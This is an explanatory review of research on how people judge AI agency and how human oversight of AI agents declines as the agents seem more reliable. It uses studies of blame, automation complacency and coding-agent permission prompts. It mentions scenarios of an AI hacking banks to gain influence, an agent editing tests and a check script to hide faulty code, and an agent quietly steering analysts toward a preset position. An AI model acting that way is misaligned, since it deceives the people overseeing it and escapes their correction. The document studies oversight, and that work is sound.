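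The other three causes are harder to isolate with population surveys. Everyone who answers in a given year has access to that year's models and reads that year's news, and most have had another year of practice. Asking how much each person uses AI helps only a little, because heavy users differ from light users in other ways. News coverage could well matter, since Chen and colleagues' video presenting language models as companions raised attributions in five minutes. But to measure its effect over several years, researchers would need groups of people who had followed different news while using the same systems.

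As AI models have become more capable, they have also become friendlier. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10 for how strongly they sought a relationship. The scores rose by almost a point a year. If a survey found that belief in AI minds had grown over the same period, we might not be able to tell whether people were responding to the models' ability or to their friendliness.

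The steering experiment suggests that friendliness could be enough to change people's beliefs about AI consciousness. Participants found the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions about equally helpful, but ended up with different beliefs.

To separate changes in people from changes in systems, researchers could keep an old model and show it to new participants each year alongside the latest one. Suppose participants rated a 2023 model 3.0 for agency when it was new, and in 2026 new participants rate it 3.4 and the newest model 3.9. Of the 0.9 rise, 0.4 would come from changes in people and 0.5 from the difference between the models. The split would be imperfect, because an old model may seem duller to people who are used to a new one. To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would also need to match the two models' manner.

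ELIZA has already served as an old model of this kind, though only over a short period. Judges took it for a human equally often in Jones and Bergen's first two Turing tests, so these tests give no sign that people are becoming more likely to take any talking program for a human. But results from a 1960s program may reveal little about how people's views of a modern agent are changing.

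## How people judge AI systems that act on their own

A chatbot mostly produces text, while an agent can also delete files or move money. People can judge an agent by its actions as well as its manner, so warmth and style may matter less than they do with chatbots. Researchers have studied these judgements with short fictional cases, mock verdicts, interviews and an hour of real analytical work. Few asked people directly what they thought the AI was trying to do.

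### An AI that hacks bank accounts

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American volunteers a short story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and people lose money. The volunteers rated the AI and its user from 0 to 100 on how much each had caused the loss, how much each was to blame and how well each could have foreseen it. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without the AI, and without the user.

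In the first experiment, the user told the AI only to make money, and the AI chose to do it by hacking. The 50 participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42. Of their written explanations, 26 per cent referred to intent or foreseeability, 20 per cent to autonomy, and only 6 per cent to the AI's capabilities.

The next experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself. In the low-agency version, the user ordered it to hack the accounts. The medium-agency version repeated the original story. In the high-agency version, after talking to the user, the AI worked out that money would increase its influence in society and decided on its own to get money by hacking. Just over 50 people read each version.

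| What the AI decided | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither goal nor means (low) | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The means (medium) | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The goal and the means (high) | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Carro and Lagnado call these levels of agency, a word they use almost interchangeably with autonomy. They varied only how far the AI came up with its own goals and means. The AI was equally able to rob a bank in all three stories, so the experiment can't show how people respond to more capable systems.

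### Why the ratings level off

The AI's causal rating rose by 17 points when it chose the means, but no further when it also chose the goal. Ratings of blame and foreseeability levelled off in the same way. If causal ratings follow the agency that people attribute, attributed agency stopped rising between the medium and high versions while the AI's actual agency in the story kept rising. The signed error, attributed minus actual agency, would then have moved in the negative direction.

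That would fit either under-attribution of agency to highly capable AI systems or an over-attribution that had shrunk but not disappeared. We can't tell which, because a rating of 78 for causing a loss isn't on the same scale as the AI's actual agency.

The upper limit of the scale doesn't explain the plateau, because participants in a later experiment gave a human who made the same choice to hack a rating of 93. Chance might explain part of it. If the ratings were as spread out as in the first experiment, comparing groups of this size would reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more, so a real rise of five or six points could easily have gone unnoticed.

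The wording of the question is a more serious problem. Both the medium-agency and the high-agency AI chose to hack, and people lost money because of the hacking, whatever its motive. A reader could recognise that the high-agency AI had formed its own plan to gain power and still, without making a mistake, consider it no more of a cause than an AI that hacked to please its user.

Participants' estimates of what would have happened without the user are a little more suggestive. They put the chance of the loss at 41 out of 100 in the medium version and 48 in the high version. We might expect a larger increase, since an AI that wants money for its own reasons has less need of a user to ask for it. But the AI in the story formed its goal after interacting with the user, so some participants may reasonably have thought that the conversation led to the goal.

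Researchers would learn more by asking readers to predict what each AI would do next. Suppose the bank blocks the hack. The AI that wants influence might try persuading people on a large scale, an alternative that Carro and Lagnado mention, while the AI that was told to make money has no reason to do so unless that would make money. Readers who made the same prediction for both would be under-attributing agency to the AI that wants influence, whatever they said about causes.

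Overseers also have a harder job than these readers, who were told what the AI had decided and why. Joel had only a changed test and a changed script to go on. The experiment therefore shows how people judge an AI's agency once they know about it, but not whether they would notice it in a log.

### The same act by a human and by an AI

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the characters, so that an AI instructs a human, either to make money by hacking or just to make money, and the human does the hacking. Together with the earlier results, this gives causal ratings for a human and an AI in each role.

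| Role in the story | Human | AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the other to hack | 82 | 56 | 26 |
| Hacks on the other's orders | 84 | 62 | 22 |
| Asks the other only to make money | 51 | 27 | 24 |
| Chooses to hack when asked to make money | 93 | 80 | 13 |

Participants treated the AI as less of a cause than a human in every role, though the difference was smallest when the AI itself had chosen the crime. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous than a human. A person who obeys a criminal order could have refused, so they seem to share its aim, whereas an AI may seem to have had no choice.

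Whether a reader is wrong to treat an AI as a mere instrument depends on the system. The reader probably underestimates the agency of a model trained to refuse criminal requests, but is right about a system that runs whatever command it receives. The swap also changes both characters at once. The AI that asks for money is followed in the chain by a human who could have earned the money honestly, and that may lower the AI's rating regardless of how much agency people think it has.

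### Developers and components

Another experiment added the company that had developed the AI. In the low-agency version, the developer had found in testing that the system could attack banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the medium-agency version, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer as a strong cause in both cases (78 and 82). Adding the developer hardly changed their ratings of the AI but lowered their ratings of the user, especially in the medium-agency version.

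The last experiment split the AI into a language model, which interpreted the request and planned each step, and an agentic tool, which carried out the steps. In the medium version, participants rated the tool 78 as a cause, the language model 69 and the user 25. The user had scored 51 when the AI was a single system, even though his request was the same.

The tool's higher rating is odd if we're interested in agency, since the language model turned a request for money into a plan to hack. People may have blamed the part closest to the damage, as they tend to do when both characters are human. But an overseer who thinks this way could repeat Joel's mistake by taking away the tool's access to the bank and leaving the model that planned the theft free to look for another tool.

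The user's falling ratings are also a reason for caution about all these numbers. Participants rated each character on a separate scale, so they could have rated someone else higher without rating the user lower, but they rated the user lower anyway. A causal rating evidently depends on who else is in the story, and can change even when nobody's agency has changed.

### Agency across kinds of AI

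Ladak and colleagues measured how much agency participants attributed to 14 AI systems, each introduced with a picture and two sentences. Average ratings ranged from 22 out of 100 for Jennie, a robotic puppy, to 39 for Cicero, a program Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. The board-game program AlphaZero, the humanoid robot Sophia and Tesla's Full Self-Driving car were also near the top. ChatGPT and two other chatbots scored lower, and their scores did not differ reliably from one another.

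The ranking does not follow capability. AlphaZero plays three board games, while ChatGPT can answer questions on a very wide range of subjects. But AlphaZero has an obvious goal, because people know that a chess player wants to win. Sophia's description mentioned only simple conversations, speeches and gestures, so its score probably owes more to its human shape than to any ability to plan.

AgentGPT was the closest to the systems that overseers now supervise. Participants read that it carried out tasks autonomously and could achieve complex goals by breaking them into subtasks, yet they rated it only slightly above ChatGPT. This seems a weak response to a fairly plain statement of agency, but the score also included self-control, and low ratings for that may have lowered it.

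Participants' agency ratings for all 14 systems fell within 18 points of one another, and every system rated lower than an ant. By Dennett's standard, this seems too low for AlphaZero, at least in chess, where assuming that it wants to win is an excellent way to predict its moves. Participants may have been thinking of life in general, where an ant has many goals and AlphaZero has none.

The systems ranked differently on moral agency. Ladak and colleagues asked how wrong it would be for each one to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. The self-driving car scored highest of the AI systems at 55, about the same as a chimpanzee, while Cicero scored relatively low. This difference may reflect only that a car can kill someone and a Diplomacy program can't. Across the AI systems, attributed agency and attributed experience predicted moral agency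 about equally strongly.

### Mock jurors who blame the machine

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* tested the link between agency and blame in November 2026, with 199 Americans acting as jurors. Each read two of four cases in which a generative AI system had contributed to an accidental harm, then divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company deploying the AI and the AI itself. One case resembled Marta's in that an AI system had deleted a business's data.

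Among the 190 participants whose answers passed the checks in both cases, 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault at least once. They did so in 37 per cent of verdicts on the lost data and 40 per cent on a leaked manuscript, but in 16 per cent on a fake kidnapping and fewer than 10 per cent on a harmful weight-loss plan.

Not all jurors who blamed the AI saw it as acting independently. One gave it 65 per cent of the fault for the lost data because it had acted "without checking with anyone first", and left the company out because it wasn't directly involved. Another gave the AI 35 per cent, but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings let it.

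These figures look much lower than the average blame of 74 that Carro and Lagnado's participants gave to an AI that chose to hack. But the jurors were dividing up 100 per cent of the blame, so any share they gave the AI left less for others. They had also learned a simplified legal test of fault, and their cases involved accidents rather than a deliberate crime.

At the end, participants rated the agency of the AI systems they use in daily life. These ratings were at most weakly correlated with blame (r = 0.12, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.02 to 0.25), so it is unlikely that people blame an AI mainly because they think AI in general has plans. The result is weaker evidence about whether they blame the particular system on trial because they think that system has plans. A juror might think that her own chatbot plans nothing but that the program that wiped a company's files knew what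 it was doing.

The jurors then learned that an AI cannot bear legal fault, and divided the blame again without it. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, they moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user instead of giving it all to the company. Some of this was rescaling, since removing one share makes the others larger. But in 26 verdicts, the victim or user received more blame than rescaling would explain. One juror had given the victim of the leaked manuscript 10 per cent and the AI 15. The juror then raised the victim's share to 25 per cent, despite learning nothing new about what the victim had done.

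Employers can't reliably learn whether overseers see agency in a system by asking them who was to blame for an incident. The answer depends on who can be blamed, how much harm was done and what the law allows, and a person can blame a machine heavily while seeing it as no more of an agent than a faulty brake.

### Analysts who adopted an agent's position

People assign blame after something has gone wrong, but much of the time they work alongside an agent with no sign of trouble, and it is harder to tell what they think it is doing. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 specialists in causal analysis worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They spent about an hour estimating how an advisory programme had affected the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended whether to extend or end the programme.

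In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), each analyst made four choices between two defensible options. For instance, they could measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs, and could weight farms equally or by how much they produced. A coin toss settled which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

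The analysts went with the agent's side 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The coin tosses for the four earlier choices still predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. An agent could therefore affect the conclusion a good deal without arguing for it directly.

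When they justified their choices afterwards, 77 per cent of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. They mostly recalled their decisions correctly, and over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's.

According to KIberblick's German article on the trial, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), none of the analysts suspected that the agent's position had been set in advance. When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60 per cent of the time. In 39 per cent of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

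The agent had a modest goal, because it selected arguments that supported the side a coin toss had given it. The analysts apparently missed where that side came from, but they may still have recognised that the agent had a preference. An analyst may have noticed that it kept pressing for yield per hectare, taken this for an honest professional opinion, and found it persuasive. She would have been wrong about the origin of the preference, but she would not have under-attributed agency.

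The 15 per cent figure isn't conclusive either. The analysts were justifying their choices, and people usually do that by giving reasons, without saying who suggested the choice. For example, a statistician who learned a method from a colleague would probably defend it in a report without mentioning the colleague.

KIberblick describes a comparison that makes the under-attribution reading even harder to establish. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. An analyst using it normally would therefore encounter a consistent bias that nobody had told it to promote. That bias might be only a habit left by training, but it could influence her as much as an assigned side would. How far people follow an agent is therefore weak evidence of whether they think it has a goal, or whether it does have one.

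The safest conclusion is that the analysts were strongly influenced and that most of their explanations did not reflect that influence. To find out whether they also misjudged the agent's agency, researchers could ask each analyst how likely it is that another copy of the agent, working on the same data for another analyst, would argue for the opposite option. Because of the coin toss, the right answer is about 50 per cent. An analyst who believed that the agent's position followed from the data might say 10 per cent. Researchers could also ask each analyst what the agent would do if she rejected its first argument, then compare her prediction with what it does.

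The trial used one task with made-up data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. Farming experts might have held firmer views on how to measure a harvest. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not necessarily an error. This makes oversight harder, because a reviewer who looks only for mistakes would find nothing wrong with either choice. A reviewer would detect the agent's influence only by comparing many analyses and noticing that they all leaned the same way.

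### Builders who still see someone there

The analysts did not know how their agent had been set up. People who set up an agent themselves might be expected to see it less as an independent being. Weizenbaum thought that a program stops seeming magical once somebody explains how it works, and ELIZA can be explained completely because its rules determine every reply.

In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions. The companions ran on general-purpose models with added memory, tools or timers that wake the model when nobody has written to it. Nine of the women described the companion as a romantic partner. One participant, P10, had once mentioned in passing that she regretted never attending a particular school. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion looked up the school's website, and she was very moved. She knew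 that a program had woken it, but she saw what it did next as "something he decided at that moment".

The timer gave the model an opportunity to act, and the model selected the search from many things it could have done. She explained the timer correctly, but her explanation did not account for that selection. Unlike ELIZA's rules, the parts these women had built did not determine what the system would do, so they could understand those parts and still see a choice in the rest.

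Whether P10 over-attributed agency depends on what she thought the choice was for. She believed that her companion was trying to find out why the school had once appealed to her. A simpler possibility is that a model with a memory file, a search tool and no other task will look up whatever the file mentions. She could compare the two explanations by adding trivial details to the file and running the model many times. If it researched her brand of toothpaste as readily as the school, the idea that it cared about her regrets would predict its behaviour no better than the simpler explanation.

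The code of such companions gives another reason for caution. The same researchers examined twelve open-source projects, though they did not run them. In one, called dylan-heartbeat, a timer wakes the model after a period of silence, and the program sends whatever the model writes to the user's phone unless the model outputs a special marker. A message that seems to show that the companion missed its user may therefore have been sent only because sending is the default. In another project, pulse, the program saves a note about each wake-up, even when the model chooses to rest, and later gives these notes back to the model, so the companion can talk about a quiet afternoon as if it had experienced one.

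Some participants openly held both views of their companion. P1 said she knew that AI has no consciousness, but that hers felt more like a being with a soul. P2 valued her companion's independent personality while accepting that it might be simulated. Either woman could sincerely give a high or a low rating in a survey, depending on whether she took the question to be about what she believed or what she experienced. We can't tell from the interviews how common this is, because the researchers looked for people who had both built a companion and formed a lasting relationship with it.

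Experiencing the companion as an independent other led participants both to expand and to restrict what they let it do. P10 went to great trouble to connect an email tool so that her companion could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. P6 let hers act freely in most matters but required it to ask before spending money. P1 changed her companion's permissions to read-only after it altered files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection, though she still thought of it as something like a person.

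## Why more reliable systems are monitored less

The analysts who took on Claude Code's position had at least read its arguments. An overseer who has worked with the same agent for months may stop reading, especially if it rarely goes wrong. Psychologists and engineers studied this problem in control rooms and cockpits decades before language models existed. They measured whether people noticed a machine's failures, but rarely asked what people thought the machine was trying to do.

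### How good performance weakens supervision

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered industrial plants in which a computer controls the process and a human operator watches it, ready to take over. Her account of what happens to the operator has roughly five steps:

1. The automatic controls work well, so failures become rare.
2. Checking seldom pays. Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour, and operators don't monitor controls effectively once these have worked acceptably for a long time.
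3. The operator's attention moves elsewhere, and she loses her up-to-date picture of what the process is doing.
4. Her skill fades. Manual skills deteriorate without use, and knowledge of the process becomes harder to recall.
5. When a failure finally occurs, she is slow to notice it and badly prepared to deal with it, although an abnormal process calls for more skill than a normal one.

Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention. Bainbridge doubted that this worked, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "approve" takes even less attention than copying a number.

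She also pointed out that automatic controls can hide a fault by compensating for it, so nobody sees the trend until it is out of control. Joel's agent similarly hid its faulty code behind a passing build. An agent that reaches its target by forbidden means looks reliable, so the behaviour its overseer is meant to stop may lead her to monitor it less.

### Experiments with imperfect automation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, produced the effect in a laboratory. Their two experiments used 40 people and a simple flight simulation. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the gauges and corrected faults. The routine missed some faults, which the participants had to catch themselves.

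*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports on 24 participants. Sixteen faults occurred in each ten-minute block. For half of the participants, the routine's reliability was constant, at either 14 of the 16 faults (87.5 per cent) or 9 (56.25 per cent). For the other half, it alternated between those two levels from block to block.

People with the changeable routine were soon catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed, while those with the constant routine caught far fewer. The difference was significant in every block after the first. When the researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-routine group improved but still did worse than the other group.

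This result is about consistency. Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the routine caught 87.5 or 56.25 per cent of the faults. With so few people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed such a difference, and neither level is close to the reliability of a good autopilot. The researchers' explanation was that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, which its consistent behaviour then reinforces.

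The effect also depended on people having other tasks. In the 1993 article, people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. Participants with all three tasks had instructions to focus on steering and fuel as well as to supervise the routine. Some of the apparent complacency may therefore have been a sensible response to the instructions. Users of coding agents are in much the same position, since they usually delegate work so that they can do something else.

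*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) provides better evidence that the level of reliability matters. In its two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. As the system became more reliable, people trusted it more and monitored it less well. Their monitoring also got worse as they gained experience with the system, and when the displays were mentally demanding. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 people without pilot training and also found more complacency when reliability was constantly high.

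The same pattern seems to hold in medicine. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people using an imperfect decision aid are least likely to catch its errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are multitasking, and when they are near the end of a shift.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments on a separate factor, the degree of automation. This rises as a machine goes from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. More automation improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed, particularly once the machine was choosing actions instead of only analysing information.

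Degree of automation is closer to autonomy than to capability. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments predict performance in complex workplaces, which they consider different in kind from simple systems. A software company that runs dozens of agents is probably more like those workplaces than like an experiment in which a student watches four gauges.

### When fewer failures lead to more missed failures

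A manager may not mind if staff catch a smaller share of failures, as long as fewer failures get through. Let f be the share of an agent's actions that fail and d the share of those failures that the overseer catches. The share of actions that fail without anyone noticing is then

U = f × (1 − d)

Suppose an agent fails in 100 of every 1,000 actions and its overseer catches 80 of those failures, so 20 go undetected. A better agent fails in only 50 of every 1,000. If the overseer now catches 70 per cent of failures, 15 go undetected. If she catches 60 per cent, the number is 20, as before, and if she catches only 40 per cent, it rises to 30. Undetected failures increase whenever the share she misses grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks.

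The next table compares two invented overseers as their agent improves. The steady overseer's detection rate is f / (f + 0.05). The other overseer's rate is f² / (f² + 0.05²), which drops faster.

| Failures per 1,000 actions | Steady overseer catches | Steady overseer misses | Relaxing overseer catches | Relaxing overseer misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 40 | 94% | 12 |
| 100 | 67% | 33 | 80% | 20 |
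| 50 | 50% | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 20 | 29% | 14 | 14% | 17 |
| 10 | 17% | 8 | 4% | 10 |

Both overseers become less watchful as the agent improves, but the steady overseer misses fewer failures with each improvement. The relaxing overseer misses more and more failures until the agent fails 50 times in 1,000 actions, and fewer after that. The number she misses can't keep rising, because nobody can miss more failures than occur. Once the agent fails fewer than 25 times in 1,000 actions, even an overseer who never looks will miss fewer failures than the relaxing overseer did at her worst.

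The number of actions may also grow, because people tend to give a reliable agent more work. When the agent improves from 50 failures per 1,000 actions to 10, the overseer who relaxes misses about 10 failures instead of 25. If her team also triples the agent's workload, she misses about 29.

The overseer can only respond to the failures she sees. Suppose an agent fails 50 times in 1,000 actions but hides 40 of the failures by editing the tests. The relaxing overseer will treat it as an agent that fails 10 times, and her detection rate will drop from 50 to 4 per cent. If that rate applies to all 50 failures, she will miss 48 of them instead of 25, although the agent hasn't improved.

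The relaxing overseer's curve changes direction, but it describes missed failures and could have the same shape even if her beliefs about the agent's goals were identical in every row of the table. None of the experiments gives a detection curve for people overseeing real AI agents, so we don't know which of the two overseers they resemble more.

### Clicking through permission prompts

Coding agents often stop to ask for permission to run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how carefully people read these requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

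Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, regardless of session length. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check let through.

Anthropic ran the study in a test environment, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. They would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a year of her own work on the disk. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

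The decline over a session may partly reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17 and 5 per cent come from different people. Someone who clicks quickly gets through more prompts, so careless testers may have been more common among those who had already seen 50. Randomising how many prompts came before the dangerous one would have prevented this, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did so. The study also compared different points in a session, not more and less reliable agents, so it supports Bainbridge's point about attention but can't show that people would watch a better agent less.

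In everyday use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a user who reads every one will also approve 97, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93 per cent. The share of rejected prompts has since fallen by more than half, from 7 to 3 per cent. The agent may be asking for fewer bad actions, users may be reading less, or the product may have attracted different users, but we can't distinguish between these explanations from the approval rate.

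By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Users are much more critical of plans, and reject 39 per cent of those that Claude presents for approval. A plan states what the agent intends to do over many steps, while a prompt may display a single line of code. But users can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one. An agent can also depart from a plan after the user approves it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions. Reading plans carefully can replace reading prompts carefully only if the agent keeps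 to its plans.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

A person can stop approving an agent's individual actions and still monitor it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5 per cent among people with around 10 sessions.

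Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That would be an encouraging exception to the pattern in the flight simulations, but part of the increase in interruptions may simply result from the change in approvals. Users who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt it. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people who found the agent frustrating may have given up before their 750th session.

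The number of interruptions doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is suspicion about what the agent was trying to achieve. However, these reasons cover only about two-thirds of interruptions, and Claude itself classified the interruptions.

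Data on Anthropic's own staff are the closest thing to a comparison of weaker and stronger agents. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell by 39 per cent, from 5.4 to 3.3. If the number of occasions that called for an intervention fell by the same proportion, the staff were as watchful as before. If it fell by less, they were letting a larger share of those occasions pass. Anthropic counted only the interventions that took place, so its figures don't show which of these happened.

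People also seem to supervise agents less when supervision is harder. Some human involvement was visible in 87 per cent of the actions that customers' agents took on the simplest tasks through Anthropic's programming interface, but in only 67 per cent of those on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each step is less practical. The people who set complex tasks may also be more experienced and more willing to leave an agent alone.

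### Following a model when it is wrong

Missing a bad command is an error of omission. People can also make errors of commission by acting on bad advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both kinds among participants who prescribed drugs using warning software. They missed prescribing errors that the software had not flagged, and they acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. Harder tasks and interruptions made no difference. The researchers had not expected this, and it doesn't fit the flight simulations well. When the alerts were correct, prescribing errors fell sharply, so a hospital that removed the software to prevent automation bias could easily do more harm than good.

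A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were always right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

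These effects are very large, but every radiologist saw ten correct suggestions first, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from that good record. Finding out would have required a second group whose early suggestions were sometimes wrong. Experience in reading mammograms gave some protection, but that is different from knowing about AI.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a similar problem with a language model. They selected questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, about the same as the model's 37.7 per cent. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly and 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance.

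Xu and colleagues see this as evidence of over-reliance. Participants tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second even when it was right, which supports this reading. But the wrong answers did not make participants less accurate on average, unlike with the radiologists. We would also expect a smaller gain without any over-reliance, because people can improve by recognising a right answer when they see one, and two wrong answers don't give them that chance. The participants were not experts, and the comparison used a test set of only 122 questions.

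In another part of the study, which is more relevant to goals, the researchers had the model split each question into smaller ones and pass the ones it was unsure about to people. This helped with searching for facts and reading long texts, but it didn't improve results on three sets of questions about detecting deception. When the task was to judge whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, the model produced smaller questions about the content of the conversation, such as gardening advice, so nobody had the task of asking what the AI was trying to do.

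Permission prompts divide an agent's work into separate commands, so a user can correctly judge that each of forty commands is harmless without considering what they do together.

### Inattention and beliefs about goals

Suppose Joel approves his sixtieth prompt of the afternoon without reading it, letting the agent change the script that checks its work. If someone had asked him just before he clicked how likely the agent was to tamper with the checks, he might have said 70 per cent and been right. In that case, his signed error is zero, even though it looks to an observer as if he missed the agent's goal again.

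*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines over-reliance as a behaviour rather than an attitude or feeling. Complacency is closer to a belief. NASA's aviation incident reporting scheme, quoted by Parasuraman and colleagues (1992), defined it partly as an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state. But people can make that assumption about a system with no goals, such as a boiler.

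How well people monitor a system also varies with their temperament. A review by MITRE (2021) describes an experiment in which 40 undergraduates monitored an automated system for failures. Those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire did worse, and they also tended to be more easily bored (a correlation of 0.60) and more prone to everyday mental lapses (0.71). A student who misses a failure because she is absent-minded is not making a judgement about the system's agency. The sample was small, however, and self-report questionnaires can correlate partly because of how people like to answer them.

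Rejecting a dangerous command doesn't require a belief about goals either. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it may be overeager to finish the user's task, misunderstand what the action will affect, be following instructions an attacker planted, or be pursuing a goal of its own. A tester who sees a command that would wipe a disk can reject it without wondering which of these is true. The 13.6 per cent who rejected it were paying attention, but we can't conclude that they attributed more agency to Claude than the rest.

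Inattention could still lead to under-attribution over time. Suppose an overseer works with an agent whose actual agency is 0.4 and judges it correctly. It gives her little trouble, so she stops reading its logs. Her employer then replaces it with a model whose agency is 0.7. If she had kept reading the logs, she might have noticed the new agent trying one route after another to reach the same result. Without that evidence, her estimate stays at 0.4 and her error becomes −0.3.

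Reliability might also affect attribution more directly. An overseer may have little reason to think about the goals of an agent that seldom surprises her, as Waytz and colleagues' work suggests, but she could equally conclude from its good record that it shares her aims. Bailey and Scerbo's finding that trust rises with reliability fits both possibilities, because they didn't measure what goals people attributed to the system.

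Researchers could separate inattention from under-attribution by planting dangerous commands, some accidental, such as deleting a folder because of a mistyped path, and others that serve a goal, such as switching off a check the agent keeps failing. Each tester would see one planted command, of either kind, at a random point in the session. If detection of both kinds fell equally as the prompts accumulated, inattention would be the simplest explanation. If testers kept catching the accidents but let more of the goal-serving commands through, they would more likely be overlooking the agent's goal. Researchers could also ask some testers, just before the planted prompt, what they expected the agent to do next, to see whether their predictions had changed too.

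## Knowledge of AI and reliance on its advice

The best-known experiment on how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it suggests that people who know a little about AI may follow its advice more readily than people who know nothing or people who know a lot. Some knowledge of AI may therefore not make people rely on it more sensibly.

### A curve that rises and then falls

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, expected people with no knowledge of AI to distrust it. People with a little knowledge would think they understood AI but miss its limits, a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. People with a lot of knowledge would rely on AI about as much as its performance justified.

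They tested this in 2022 with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they saw ten more aircraft, for 7 or 10 seconds each, with some features hidden. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI then recommended an answer, and participants could switch to it. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right, and whether participants read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still in training.

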